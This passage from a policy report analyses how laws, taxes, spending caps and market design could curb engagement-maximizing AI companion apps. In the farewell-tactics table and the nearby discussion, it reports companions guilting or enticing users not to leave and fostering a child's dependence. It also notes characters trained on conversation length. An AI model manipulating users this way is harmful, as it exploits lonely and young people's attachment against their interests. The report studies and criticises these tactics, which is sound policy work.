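Reminders are the easiest duty to check and probably the least effective. Many users will never see one. People spend an average of a little over 70 minutes a day on Talkie and Xingye, which is below China's two-hour threshold even in a single sitting. California's three-hour reminder should appear even less often. The heaviest users will see reminders, but a company with flat subscriptions may already lose money on their extra hours, so it can comply without giving up income.

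A TikTok test suggests that stronger prompts can also have little effect. TikTok set a default limit of 60 minutes a day for teenagers, who could keep watching by entering a passcode. Average use in the test fell from about 108.5 minutes a day to 107, according to internal documents that NPR described in its 2024 article *TikTok executives know about app's effect on teens, lawsuit documents allege*. The documents also indicated that TikTok judged the tool partly by whether it improved public trust, so a company can value a time limit that hardly reduces use.

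Gambling sites have tested pop-ups on people during long sessions. *Testing normative and self-appraisal feedback in an online slot-machine pop-up in a real-world setting* (Auer and Griffiths, 2015) studied a message that appeared after 1,000 consecutive games. Almost all players kept playing after they saw it. With a plain message, 0.67% stopped at once, compared with 1.39% for a more detailed message that compared them with other players and addressed common mistaken beliefs.

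Limits that people choose for themselves seem to work better. In the experiment by Allcott and colleagues, participants set their limits a day ahead, and use fell by 16%. A companion app could offer the same tool. The French survey that Galissaire describes suggests some demand for it, since 59% of teenagers who used AI companions said they spent more time on them than they would like, compared with 45% for general-purpose AI. The survey did not ask teenagers to try a limit or pay for one.

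Another weakness of reminders that a companion is an AI is that most users already know. Neuro-sama's fans know that it is an AI and still call it a friend. A reminder could help someone who has begun to believe that a character is conscious or has a secret message for them, but it gives an attached user no new reason to leave. China also lets the service deliver its two-hour reminder as part of the dialogue. If the character does this by saying it is worried about how long the user has been up, the reminder could strengthen the bond.

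### China's limits on gaming

The best-known attempt to impose time limits by law is China's 2019 restriction on video games, which limited minors to 90 minutes on most days and three hours on public holidays. *No evidence that Chinese playtime mandates reduced heavy gaming in one segment of the video games industry* (Zendle et al., 2023) analysed more than seven billion hours of play from before and after the change and found no overall fall in heavy play. Accounts were slightly more likely to play heavily afterwards. But the data did not show players' ages, so adults who played more could have hidden a fall among minors.

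In 2021 the government went much further and allowed minors to play online games only from 8 to 9 p.m. on Fridays, weekends and public holidays. Companies had to check players' identities against a national system. Tencent, the largest Chinese games company, reported that minors' share of time on its games in China fell from 6.4% in September 2020 to 0.7% a year later. The true drop was probably smaller, since a child who borrows a grandparent's account is recorded as an adult.

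The gaming rules suggest that a time limit can work if the company must lock people out and can identify them. The rules on companions include only part of this. China requires companies to identify minors but leaves the time limit to guardians, and the American laws rely mostly on reminders and parental controls. Parents may not use these controls much. In the French survey, 40% of children aged 11 and 12 said they used general-purpose AI at least weekly, but the figure based on parents' answers was 26%. Only 32% of parents felt well enough supported to help their children use AI.

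A strict time limit would also create risks for companion users that it does not create for gamers. A lonely teenager locked out of a companion at 9 p.m. might go to sleep, call a friend or switch to an app with fewer safeguards. If they were describing suicidal thoughts, cutting them off could be dangerous, so a time limit for companions needs an exception for crises.

### Named tactics and general duties

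When a law bans specific tactics, companies know what to avoid and regulators can test whether they comply. Anyone can open an account, say goodbye 200 times and count the replies that use a given tactic, as De Freitas and colleagues did. But companies may switch to a tactic that the law doesn't name. The table below applies four rules to replies from their audit, based on a plausible reading that no court has confirmed.

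| Reply to a goodbye | California's reminders | Washington's ban | New York's ban | China's exit rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Please don't leave, I need you!" | Allowed | Banned | Banned | Banned |
| "You're leaving already?" | Allowed | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| An offer of a new selfie | Allowed | Unclear | Probably allowed | Probably banned |
| Carrying on as if the user had said nothing | Allowed | Probably allowed | Probably allowed | Banned |

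China's rule is the broadest because it depends on what the user asked for, not on which emotion the character appeals to. But it applies only when the user has asked to leave the service. "Log out" is surely such a request, while "I should probably sleep soon" may not be. Companies could settle most cases by treating any clear farewell as a request to leave and allowing the character one friendly reply that raises no new topic.

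The American bans on making users feel guilty would remove the tactics that worked worst for companies in the farewell experiments. If companies switch to arousing curiosity instead, minors could stay longer than before, though they might resent it less.

A general duty to avoid dependence is harder to evade in this way. Roeingh gives the example of a companion that remembers a child was lonely yesterday, says it missed the child and promises to always be there. No single message looks harmful, but over months the child may come to rely on the companion instead of on other people. The KIDS Act's duty to avoid dependency could cover this pattern, which a ban on named phrases would miss.

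Violations are hard to prove because dependency develops slowly, the same design may affect a ten-year-old and a 17-year-old differently, and some attachment is part of what makes a companion comforting. A company could test for dependency with a randomized comparison lasting a few months, which the KIDS Act's risk assessments might encourage. But Roeingh points out that Article 14 does not expressly address how companies train their models. A provider could assess the finished character carefully and still select replies that keep people talking. China's ban on making addiction a goal comes closer to regulating the training objective, although companies can keep the same measure under a more acceptable name.

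The rules therefore work best together. A general duty gives a company a reason to measure its users' dependence, and a few specific bans let outsiders check the company's behaviour without access to its data.

### Free speech

American laws that restrict what a character can say may violate the First Amendment. Tech:NYC, an industry group whose members include Google and Meta, has raised this concern about New York's law, according to Brinsa. In 2011 the Supreme Court struck down a California ban on selling violent video games to minors, partly because children have speech rights. New York's law restricts a chatbot's personal opinions, even when the user asks for them, and outputs that suggest the chatbot is a fictional human character. Taken literally, the law would prevent a homework tool from speaking as Juliet to a 15-year-old studying Shakespeare.

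Supporters can reply that the law regulates the design of a product rather than speech, a distinction the judge in the Character.AI case used. This argument is convincing for memory, rewards and exit buttons, since a rule that an app must close on request applies whatever the character is saying. It is much less convincing for opinions and flattery, which consist of words. Requirements to disclose plain facts, such as that the user is talking to an AI, are usually easier to defend in American courts. Rules requiring such reminders are therefore the legally safest, but they probably do the least to reduce use.

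### Age checks

Laws that protect only minors depend on identifying them, and asking users for their age does not work well. In the French survey, 16% of children aged 11 and 12 regularly used AI companions, although most of these services officially require users to be at least 13. Stronger checks may use an identity document, an age estimate from a face scan or confirmation from another company. Each can exclude some adults by mistake, and a leak that tied people's names to their use of a romantic companion could be very embarrassing.

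New York tries to reduce these risks by requiring companies to offer more than one method of checking age, including at least one that does not need government identification or that keeps the user anonymous to the company. Companies must delete the information immediately after the check. The European Union is developing an age verification app, and Parliament has insisted that age checks be accurate and preserve minors' privacy. A well-designed system can confirm that someone is over 18 without revealing who they are, but users have to trust that it works as promised.

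In 2025 the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law that requires age checks on pornography sites. That ruling helps states that want to restrict sexual companion chatbots. It may help New York less, because the state's age check also applies to general assistants, and most chatbot conversations are legal for minors.

Companies may prefer to exclude minors altogether. On Character.AI, minors held about 10% of American accounts. If each minor brought in as much revenue as other users, excluding them would have cost the company roughly $0.5 million a month at its August 2026 revenue. A single successful case under New York's law could cost more than that with only 20 violations at the maximum penalty. Children would be safer from companion apps that enforced the exclusion, but some would lie about their age or turn to less careful services. They would also lose whatever comfort the companions had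 given them.

### Vague rules

New York's ban on flattery is hard to apply to ordinary conversation. The Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank that Brinsa cites, gives the example of a chatbot that says it is proud of a child for confiding in it. A court could see that reply as harmless support or as illegal flattery. The law also applies to features that produce a restricted output "at any point", so one bad reply from a generally careful chatbot might violate it.

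The memory rule could make a chatbot less safe. In another example from the Future of Privacy Forum, a child mentions a peanut allergy and returns the next day to ask about a sweet that contains peanuts. The chatbot might not be allowed to use the earlier conversation to warn them. The KIDS Act avoids this problem with its safety exception, though companies will have to decide which memories are necessary for safety. A broad exception would let them bring back most of the memory the rule is supposed to prevent.

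Critics of the Chinese Measures have raised similar concerns. Dong and Wang (2026), two legal scholars, find the definitions unclear and the categories of vulnerable people too crude. They would give different duties to companies that supply a model and those that offer it to the public, and would protect users based on their mental state as well as their age. This could protect a depressed adult whom age-based rules ignore, but companies would have to collect or infer information about users' mental health to identify who needs protection.

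Vague wording is at least harder to work around than a precise list, as the "one more thing" line shows, and legislators cannot predict every tactic that a model will learn. New York's attorney general can make rules that clarify the law, and California holds companies to a standard of reasonable measures, with audits to check whether they meet it. Those audits could be more useful than a maximum fine if auditors can see what the company optimizes for as well as what its characters say.

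### A patchwork of state laws

A company that serves the whole United States has to follow a dozen laws with different definitions. Five of the states that Tobey and colleagues compare cover any bot that simulates human conversation, while most of the others cover only bots that have humanlike features and maintain a relationship over time. Colorado and Georgia expect companies to estimate users' ages, although Georgia does so only in proportion to the risk of sexual content. New York requires more than either state from January 2027. Legal advice costs about the same whether an app has 10,000 users or 10 million, so these differences favour large companies.

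Business groups also object to the breadth of the rules. The Business Council of New York State's *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)* warned that an earlier version of New York's bill would cover tutoring, coding and shopping tools. The exceptions in the final version cover such a tool only if it cannot discuss anything else, and many tools that run on general models can. But a narrow definition would miss much of the companionship that people get from AI. Tech Policy Press' *Intimate Functionality* argues that rules about sexual features overlook designs that create dependence, which general assistants also have.

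All twelve states require disclosure and a crisis protocol. For many features, a company can apply the strictest version of a rule everywhere. It is most likely to do so when the rule costs little to follow, such as one requiring a reminder or a link to a crisis line. Memory and affectionate characters help to sell subscriptions, so a company has a strong reason to keep a separate version of these features for each state and to check ages only where the law requires it.

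Congress could replace the state laws with a single standard, and a bill called the Youth AI Privacy Act is before the U.S. Senate. A single standard would reduce compliance costs but would also end the differences between states that could show how well each law works. If companies keep separate versions of their chatbots for different states, researchers could repeat the farewell audit from accounts in Washington, New York and a state without such a law, and compare how often the characters try to stop a teenager from leaving.

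## Prices, advertising limits and other market levers

A company barred from making users feel guilty for leaving still has the same financial incentive to keep them talking. Taxes, spending limits and easier switching between services could weaken that incentive while letting the company design the character. Most of these measures would cover adults as well as children, and they raise fewer free-speech problems than rules about what a character may say. But a company will choose the cheapest response, which may not help its users.

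### From advertising to subscriptions

Acemoglu, Huttenlocher and colleagues (2025), in *Online Business Models, Digital Ads, and User Welfare*, make an economic argument for subscriptions. In their model, a platform combines entertainment with ads for a product that suits some users and not others. Sophisticated users know how often a targeted ad makes an unsuitable product look good, while naive users underestimate this. After seeing a promising ad, a user estimates the chance that the product suits them as:

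chance = (q × t) ÷ (q × t + (1 − q) × f)

Here q is the share of users the product suits, t is the chance that the ad looks promising to one of them, and f is the chance that it looks promising to anyone else. Suppose q = 0.5, t = 0.8 and f = 0.4. Sophisticated users who find the ad promising put the chance that the product suits them at 67%. Naive users who believe that f is only 0.1 put it at 89%, so they buy too much.

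This makes naive users valuable to advertisers. If the platform must choose between ads and a subscription fee, and some users are naive enough, it chooses ads and shows so many that sophisticated users stay away. The naive users are worse off than if the platform did not exist. Sophisticated users lose too, because the extra demand lets the advertiser raise its product's price for everyone. A platform that can offer both sells an ad-free subscription to sophisticated users and shows heavy advertising to naive ones.

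Competition between platforms doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Two rival platforms undercut each other until the subscription fee reaches zero, and if ads are informative enough to influence purchases, both then get their revenue from advertising. Competition reduces the number of ads, but each platform still makes them as misleading as it can.

Companions may make people more naive about ads, since a recommendation from a trusted character can feel like a friend's advice. Tang and Shin (2026) report in *You probably wouldn't notice if an AI chatbot slipped ads* that many participants said a chatbot had influenced their decisions. Acemoglu and colleagues assume that everyone spends the same fixed time on the platform, so their model covers bad purchases but cannot show whether subscriptions would reduce dependence or lost sleep. Chai sold subscriptions and still trained its characters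 on conversation length.

A company can also keep both kinds of income by showing ads on a cheaper paid plan, as OpenAI does with Go, or by making the free version unpleasant enough that people pay to avoid it. An experiment on Pandora, an American music service, suggests that the second method works. In *Measuring Consumer Sensitivity to Audio Advertising*, Huang, Reiley and Riabov (2018) randomly assigned almost 35 million listeners to hear different amounts of advertising for 21 months. Those who heard more ads listened less, but more of them bought the ad-free subscription.

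### The price of replacing ten cents

Suppose an app earns 10 cents per user per month, all of it from advertising. This is about what Talkie and Xingye earn from all sources. If the app drops its ads but keeps its free users, the share of users who must subscribe is:

paying share = 10 cents ÷ (monthly price × (1 − store commission))

| Monthly price | Company's part after a 30% commission | Share who must pay | Share with a 15% commission |
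|---|---|---|---|
| $1.99 | $1.39 | 7.2% | 5.9% |
| $4.99 | $3.49 | 2.9% | 2.4% |
| $9.99 | $6.99 | 1.4% | 1.2% |
| $19.99 | $13.99 | 0.7% | 0.6% |

At $9.99, it would be enough for one user in 70 (about 1.4%) to pay. That looks achievable, since about 2.3% of Character.AI's users paid this price at its peak. Across the category, fewer than 5% of users subscribe, according to research by the advertising-quality firm Deepsee.io, cited in *Explaining companion chatbot* (Rijo, 2026). But if each subscriber brought in only 60 cents a month, the average for Talkie and Xingye's payers, about 17% of users would have to pay, even before commission.

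The company could also close the free version and save the cost of those conversations. Suppose each free user costs 8 cents a month and a million of them produce a monthly profit of $20,000. A subscriber at $9.99 who costs $1 a month to serve leaves about $6. The company would need only 3,340 subscribers, a third of a percent of its former users, to make the same profit, but everyone else would lose access to the app.

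Whether that would be good depends on what the free users were getting from it. *Monetizing Intelligence* finds that advertising can pay for useful service to people who would get nothing from a platform that sold only subscriptions. In its model, people on ad-free plans are worse off when the platform adds advertising, because the plans just below theirs get worse and the platform can then charge them more for the same service.

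### Taxing or limiting advertising

A tax on advertising would make subscriptions relatively more profitable. Acemoglu and Johnson, in *The Urgent Need to Tax Digital Advertising*, want to tax digital ad revenue but not subscriptions. The tax would take 50% of digital ad revenue above $500 million, according to Cool Zone Media's *A Nobel Economist's Plan To Tax Digital Ads*. OpenAI would owe $1.25 billion a year on ad revenue of $3 billion. Character.AI would owe nothing, nor would Talkie and Xingye, which earned $11.2 million from ads in nine months. The threshold spares small publishers, but it also exempts the companion apps that depend most on ads.

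Without a threshold, the tax could change how much free conversation a company wants to offer. In the model by Acemoglu and colleagues, a flat tax on advertising revenue improves welfare if the rate is high enough, though they do not estimate the rate. The profit-per-user formula gives a rough idea of how high it might need to be. If an hour with a free user brings in 6 cents from ads and costs 2 cents in computing, a 50% tax cuts the profit from 4 cents to 1 cent, and any rate above 67% turns it into a loss. Cheaper inference would make the tax a much weaker limit on use. If computing cost a fifth of a cent per hour, the rate would have to exceed 97% to cause a loss.

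Companies can also pass a tax on to advertisers. After Austria and Britain introduced taxes on digital revenue in 2020, Google added a 5% fee to ads shown in Austria and a 2% fee to ads shown in Britain. A companion app could avoid the tax by taking a commission on what users buy through a character, unless the law counts that as advertising.

Legislators have mostly proposed limits on advertising to children. The Youth AI Privacy Act, a bill in the U.S. Senate, would ban targeted ads to users a company knows are minors. An earlier version of California's new law would have required operators to prevent product advertising in conversations with a child, according to an analysis of that version, the California Legislature's *SB 1119*. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Advertising Disclosure Act* (2026) would require chatbots to disclose sponsored content in their replies to users of all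 ages. The attorneys general who intervened in Character.AI's bankruptcy want any buyer to offer an advertising opt-out that covers the user's whole account instead of a single device, according to Rijo's *Character.ai faces 40 attorneys general over who can buy its users' chats* (2026).

Voluntary limits can change quickly. OpenAI revised its advertising rules for ChatGPT four times between March and August 2026 and now allows some health and finance ads (Southern, 2026, *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT*).

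*Monetizing Intelligence* identifies conditions in which a moderate cap on the number of ads gives consumers more total benefit than either a ban or no limit, because some advertising still pays for the service. For companions, it matters whether the cap applies per hour or per day. An app limited to ten ads an hour earns more by keeping a user for two hours instead of one. If the limit is ten ads a day, any conversation after the tenth ad costs the company money and brings in no more ad revenue. A daily cap would therefore give the company a reason to let free users end the conversation, although the company could respond by making each ad longer or more persuasive.

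### Caps on gifts and purchases

Once a user reaches a monthly spending limit, a company can't earn more from them that month by making another emotional appeal. The limit would mostly affect the heaviest spenders. Suppose that 90 of an app's buyers spend $5 a month and ten spend $45, so the ten account for half of its $900 in sales. A $20 cap would reduce sales by 28% and lower the ten buyers' share to 31%. The company would then have less reason to design its characters around a few very attached people.

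China has the most experience with such caps. Since 2019, it has limited players aged 8 to 15 to spending 200 yuan (about $30) a month on an online game, and those aged 16 and 17 to 400 yuan. In 2020, the broadcasting regulator told live-streaming platforms to ban gifts from minors and to limit how much anyone could give at once, per day and per month. When a viewer reaches half the daily or monthly limit, the platform has to remind them and ask for confirmation. These rules show that caps are practical where platforms know who their users are, but not how much caps reduce spending.

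Investors expected spending caps for adults to be costly for game companies. In December 2023, Chinese regulators proposed spending limits for all online game players and a ban on daily login rewards. Tencent's shares fell by about 12% in a day, and NetEase's fell by about a quarter. The draft disappeared from the regulator's website the following month.

Limits that users set for themselves are easier to introduce but may do little to reduce spending, because people can choose limits so high that they never reach them. *Deposit Limit Prompt in Online Gambling for Reducing Gambling Intensity* (Ivanova, Magnusson and Carlbring, 2019) reports a trial that randomly assigned more than 4,000 online gamblers to receive either a prompt to set a deposit limit or no prompt. Prompted gamblers were much more likely to set a limit, but their losses were not measurably lower.

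Companies and users can also get round a compulsory cap. Until 2019, South Korea limited adults to spending 500,000 won (then a little over $400) a month on computer games, but the cap did not cover mobile games. A companion app could move sales to its website, sell a more expensive subscription, or let people open a second account. On a stream like Neuro-sama's, a cap on each viewer would stop one fan from buying hundreds of subscriptions in a night, but thousands of fans could still buy a few each. It would also stop some adults from spending money they can afford on something they enjoy.

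### App stores and payment companies

Apple and Google can remove an app, restrict who sees it and set the commission they take from its sales. Apple already rewards retention to some extent, because since 2016 it has cut its commission from 30% to 15% once a subscriber has stayed for a year. On a $9.99 subscription, that gives the developer an extra $1.50 a month. A store could take a higher commission on virtual currency than on subscriptions. That would make selling relationship levels less attractive, but it would also give companies another reason to discourage cancellation.

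App store age ratings can be a weak safeguard because they rely on information that developers declare themselves. According to Rijo, Deepsee.io examined 4,346 companion apps and found that 60% had a rating open to minors. On Apple's store, 1,058 listings had the 4+ rating, which is for apps with no objectionable material. Of 306 apps on both stores, 106 were open to minors on Google's but rated 17+ on Apple's. Strict enforcement also costs the stores money, because they earn commission on what users spend.

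Card companies can act faster because few apps can sell anything without them. In December 2020, Visa and Mastercard stopped processing payments on Pornhub after a newspaper column described videos of child abuse there, and within days the site had removed most of its videos. In July 2025, the game store itch.io hid its adult games from search under pressure from payment companies.

Both cases involved sexual content that could embarrass the card companies or expose them to legal risk. The card companies have much less reason to care whether a character makes it hard for users to end a conversation. Their rules are therefore more likely to change what romantic companions say about sex than how long they keep people talking. An app could also replace card payments with advertising, which would give its developer a stronger incentive to increase hours of use.

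### Moving a character to a rival app

Users could leave a bad app more easily if they could take a character and its memories with them. *Memory Power Asymmetry in Human-AI Relationships* (2025) argues that losing intimate memories makes switching psychologically as well as practically harder, and that a strong right to move one's data would make it easier. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) predicts that AI agents will do most of the tedious work of moving between services, but argues that an interaction history users cannot export would still tie them to a service.

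Utah was the first state to require social media platforms to let users move their data, according to Bloomberg Government's *California Looks at Utah Approach to Online Data* (2026). Newer bills extend the idea to AI. California's AB 2169 covers what users tell a model, their interactions with it and the data these generate, according to BillTrack50 (2026). The Kentucky General Assembly's *An Act relating to data privacy, portability, and interoperability* (2026) lists prompts, conversation histories, files and preferences. Both bills exclude trade secrets, and a company could argue that a character's instructions and the model behind it are trade secrets.

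A user might then receive thousands of pages of chat without the character they had been talking to. Even if the character's instructions were included, another model would probably speak differently, and GPT-4o's users noticed such differences immediately. *Data Portability Revisited* (2026) cites the argument that a right to portability is meaningless if people cannot use it in practice. Practical use for companions would require a common format for memories and personalities, and rival services that could import it.

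If the court approves Character.AI's sale, adults' accounts, characters and chat histories will move to the buyer with the app. Users cannot easily move this data to another service themselves. The company promises uninterrupted access in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction*. *Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats* (2026) reports that the company argued its privacy policy already allowed the transfer.

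Evidence from older markets suggests that portability increases competition. Viard (2007) found in *Do Switching Costs Make Markets More or Less Competitive?* that AT&T and MCI cut their prices after American businesses gained the right to keep their toll-free numbers when they changed phone companies. *LLM Agents Are the Antidote to Walled Gardens* (2025) cites evidence that platforms with lower switching costs have more turnover and stronger competition, but notes that some economists dispute that this holds generally.

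More competition for companions could mean lower prices and better behaviour, or it could mean more effort to capture attention. A company that expects customers to leave soon has less reason to protect its future income from them. Suppose a subscriber brings in $8 a month after commission. A pushy sales tactic would add 50 cents a month but raise monthly churn by one percentage point. Its effect on lifetime value depends on how high churn already is:

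| Churn without the tactic | Lifetime value without it | Lifetime value with it |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | $160.00 | $141.67 |
| 20% | $40.00 | $40.48 |

The tactic clearly hurts the company when customers stay for 20 months on average, but helps it slightly when they stay for five. But portability also makes it easier for annoyed users to leave. If the tactic raised churn by two points instead of one, the last figure would fall to $38.64 and the company would do better without it. The result depends on whether easy switching mainly leads users to leave companies that treat them badly or mainly shortens all customer relationships.

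Rival apps could also use portability to recruit users. An app with few safeguards might invite people to bring their AI partner somewhere that won't interrupt them with reminders. Users who accepted would give it their most intimate conversations, including whatever they had said about other people. A portability law could reduce this danger by letting users choose which memories to move and by requiring the new app to follow the same safety and privacy rules as the old one.

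### Public benefit corporations

Flourish, the one app in the farewell audit that never manipulated users, is a public benefit corporation. This legal form lets managers earn less for the sake of users but puts little pressure on them to do so. In Delaware, where many American companies are incorporated, directors of these corporations must balance shareholders' financial interests with the stated public benefit and the interests of people the company affects. Only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue to enforce that duty. The company must report to shareholders at least every two years, but the law does not require an outside check.

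A company can also become a public benefit corporation without giving up advertising, or drop the status later. OpenAI's business became one in October 2025 and began testing ads in ChatGPT the following February. xAI started as one but had dropped the status by May 2024, more than a year before it released Ani. Shareholders could more easily enforce a charter that named a specific duty, such as never training characters to delay a user's exit, than one that made a general promise to benefit humanity.

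### Well-being measures that outsiders check

If companies had to publish how their users fared, parents, app stores and investors could compare apps on something other than popularity. The independent audits in California's SB 1119 are a step in this direction. The law also lets children sue if a violation causes them actual harm, according to WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026). Two other new laws, AB 1405 and SB 813, create a framework for independent organizations to check AI systems. According to the privacy group EPIC, a federal bill would require monthly assessments of chatbots for emotional dependence and compulsive use. It would also give users access to their chat logs, according to the bill's text (U.S. Congress, 2026).

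Published scores can backfire if companies improve them by changing whom they serve. *Is More Information Better?* (Dranove et al., 2003) found that after New York and Pennsylvania published death rates for heart-bypass surgery, surgeons and hospitals shifted operations toward healthier patients, and sicker patients had worse outcomes. A companion app could similarly raise its users' average well-being score by discouraging lonely people, who start with lower well-being, from using it.

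The choice of respondents can also distort the result. Suppose 40 of 100 new users leave unhappy, with an average well-being score of 3 out of 10, while the other 60 stay and average 7. A survey of current users would give an average of 7, but the average for everyone who joined is 5.4. An outside auditor should therefore choose the sample, include people who have left, and set the questions before seeing any answers.

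A better measure would be to randomly assign users to a more or a less engaging character and compare the results, as Chai and Meta could have done. Both groups would include roughly the same number of lonely users, so turning them away would not improve the company's result. However, a test lasting months would be expensive for a small app company.

### Whether users will pay for restraint

There is some demand for products that help people use them less. Participants in the digital addiction experiment valued their screen-time limits at the equivalent of about $6 a month. The Light Phone, which has no web browser or social media, sells for several hundred dollars. But it is a niche product, and ordinary phones already include time limits at no extra charge, so a companion company would struggle to charge much for a limit alone. It could still include one in a subscription, and shorter conversations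 would also reduce its computing bill.

Restraint can also be profitable because it retains users. Meta's analysts reported in 2022 that Facebook had tested sending some users far fewer notifications. Use fell at first, then recovered over several months and ended higher, and users were more satisfied. At Google, Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015) found in *Focusing on the Long-term* that poor ads teach people to ignore later ones, and the company halved the number of ads in its mobile search results. In the Pandora experiment, extra ads reduced listening about three times as much over the full 21 months as a one-month test would have shown.

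These examples suggest that companies sometimes annoy users more than is profitable because their tests are too short. But the examples involve notifications and ads, which people mostly find irritating. An affectionate companion is different because users may enjoy the feature that makes them dependent, and a longer test could show that the feature also increases retention.

People who need limits may also be the least likely to choose them. In the model by Acemoglu and colleagues, a planner who wanted to help naive users would show them fewer ads than it showed sophisticated users, but the naive users would choose the plan with more ads. A companion that shuts off at 11 p.m. may likewise attract people who already go to bed on time. Giving everyone a default limit that they can change with a day's notice would reach more of the people who need one, without forcing anyone to keep it.
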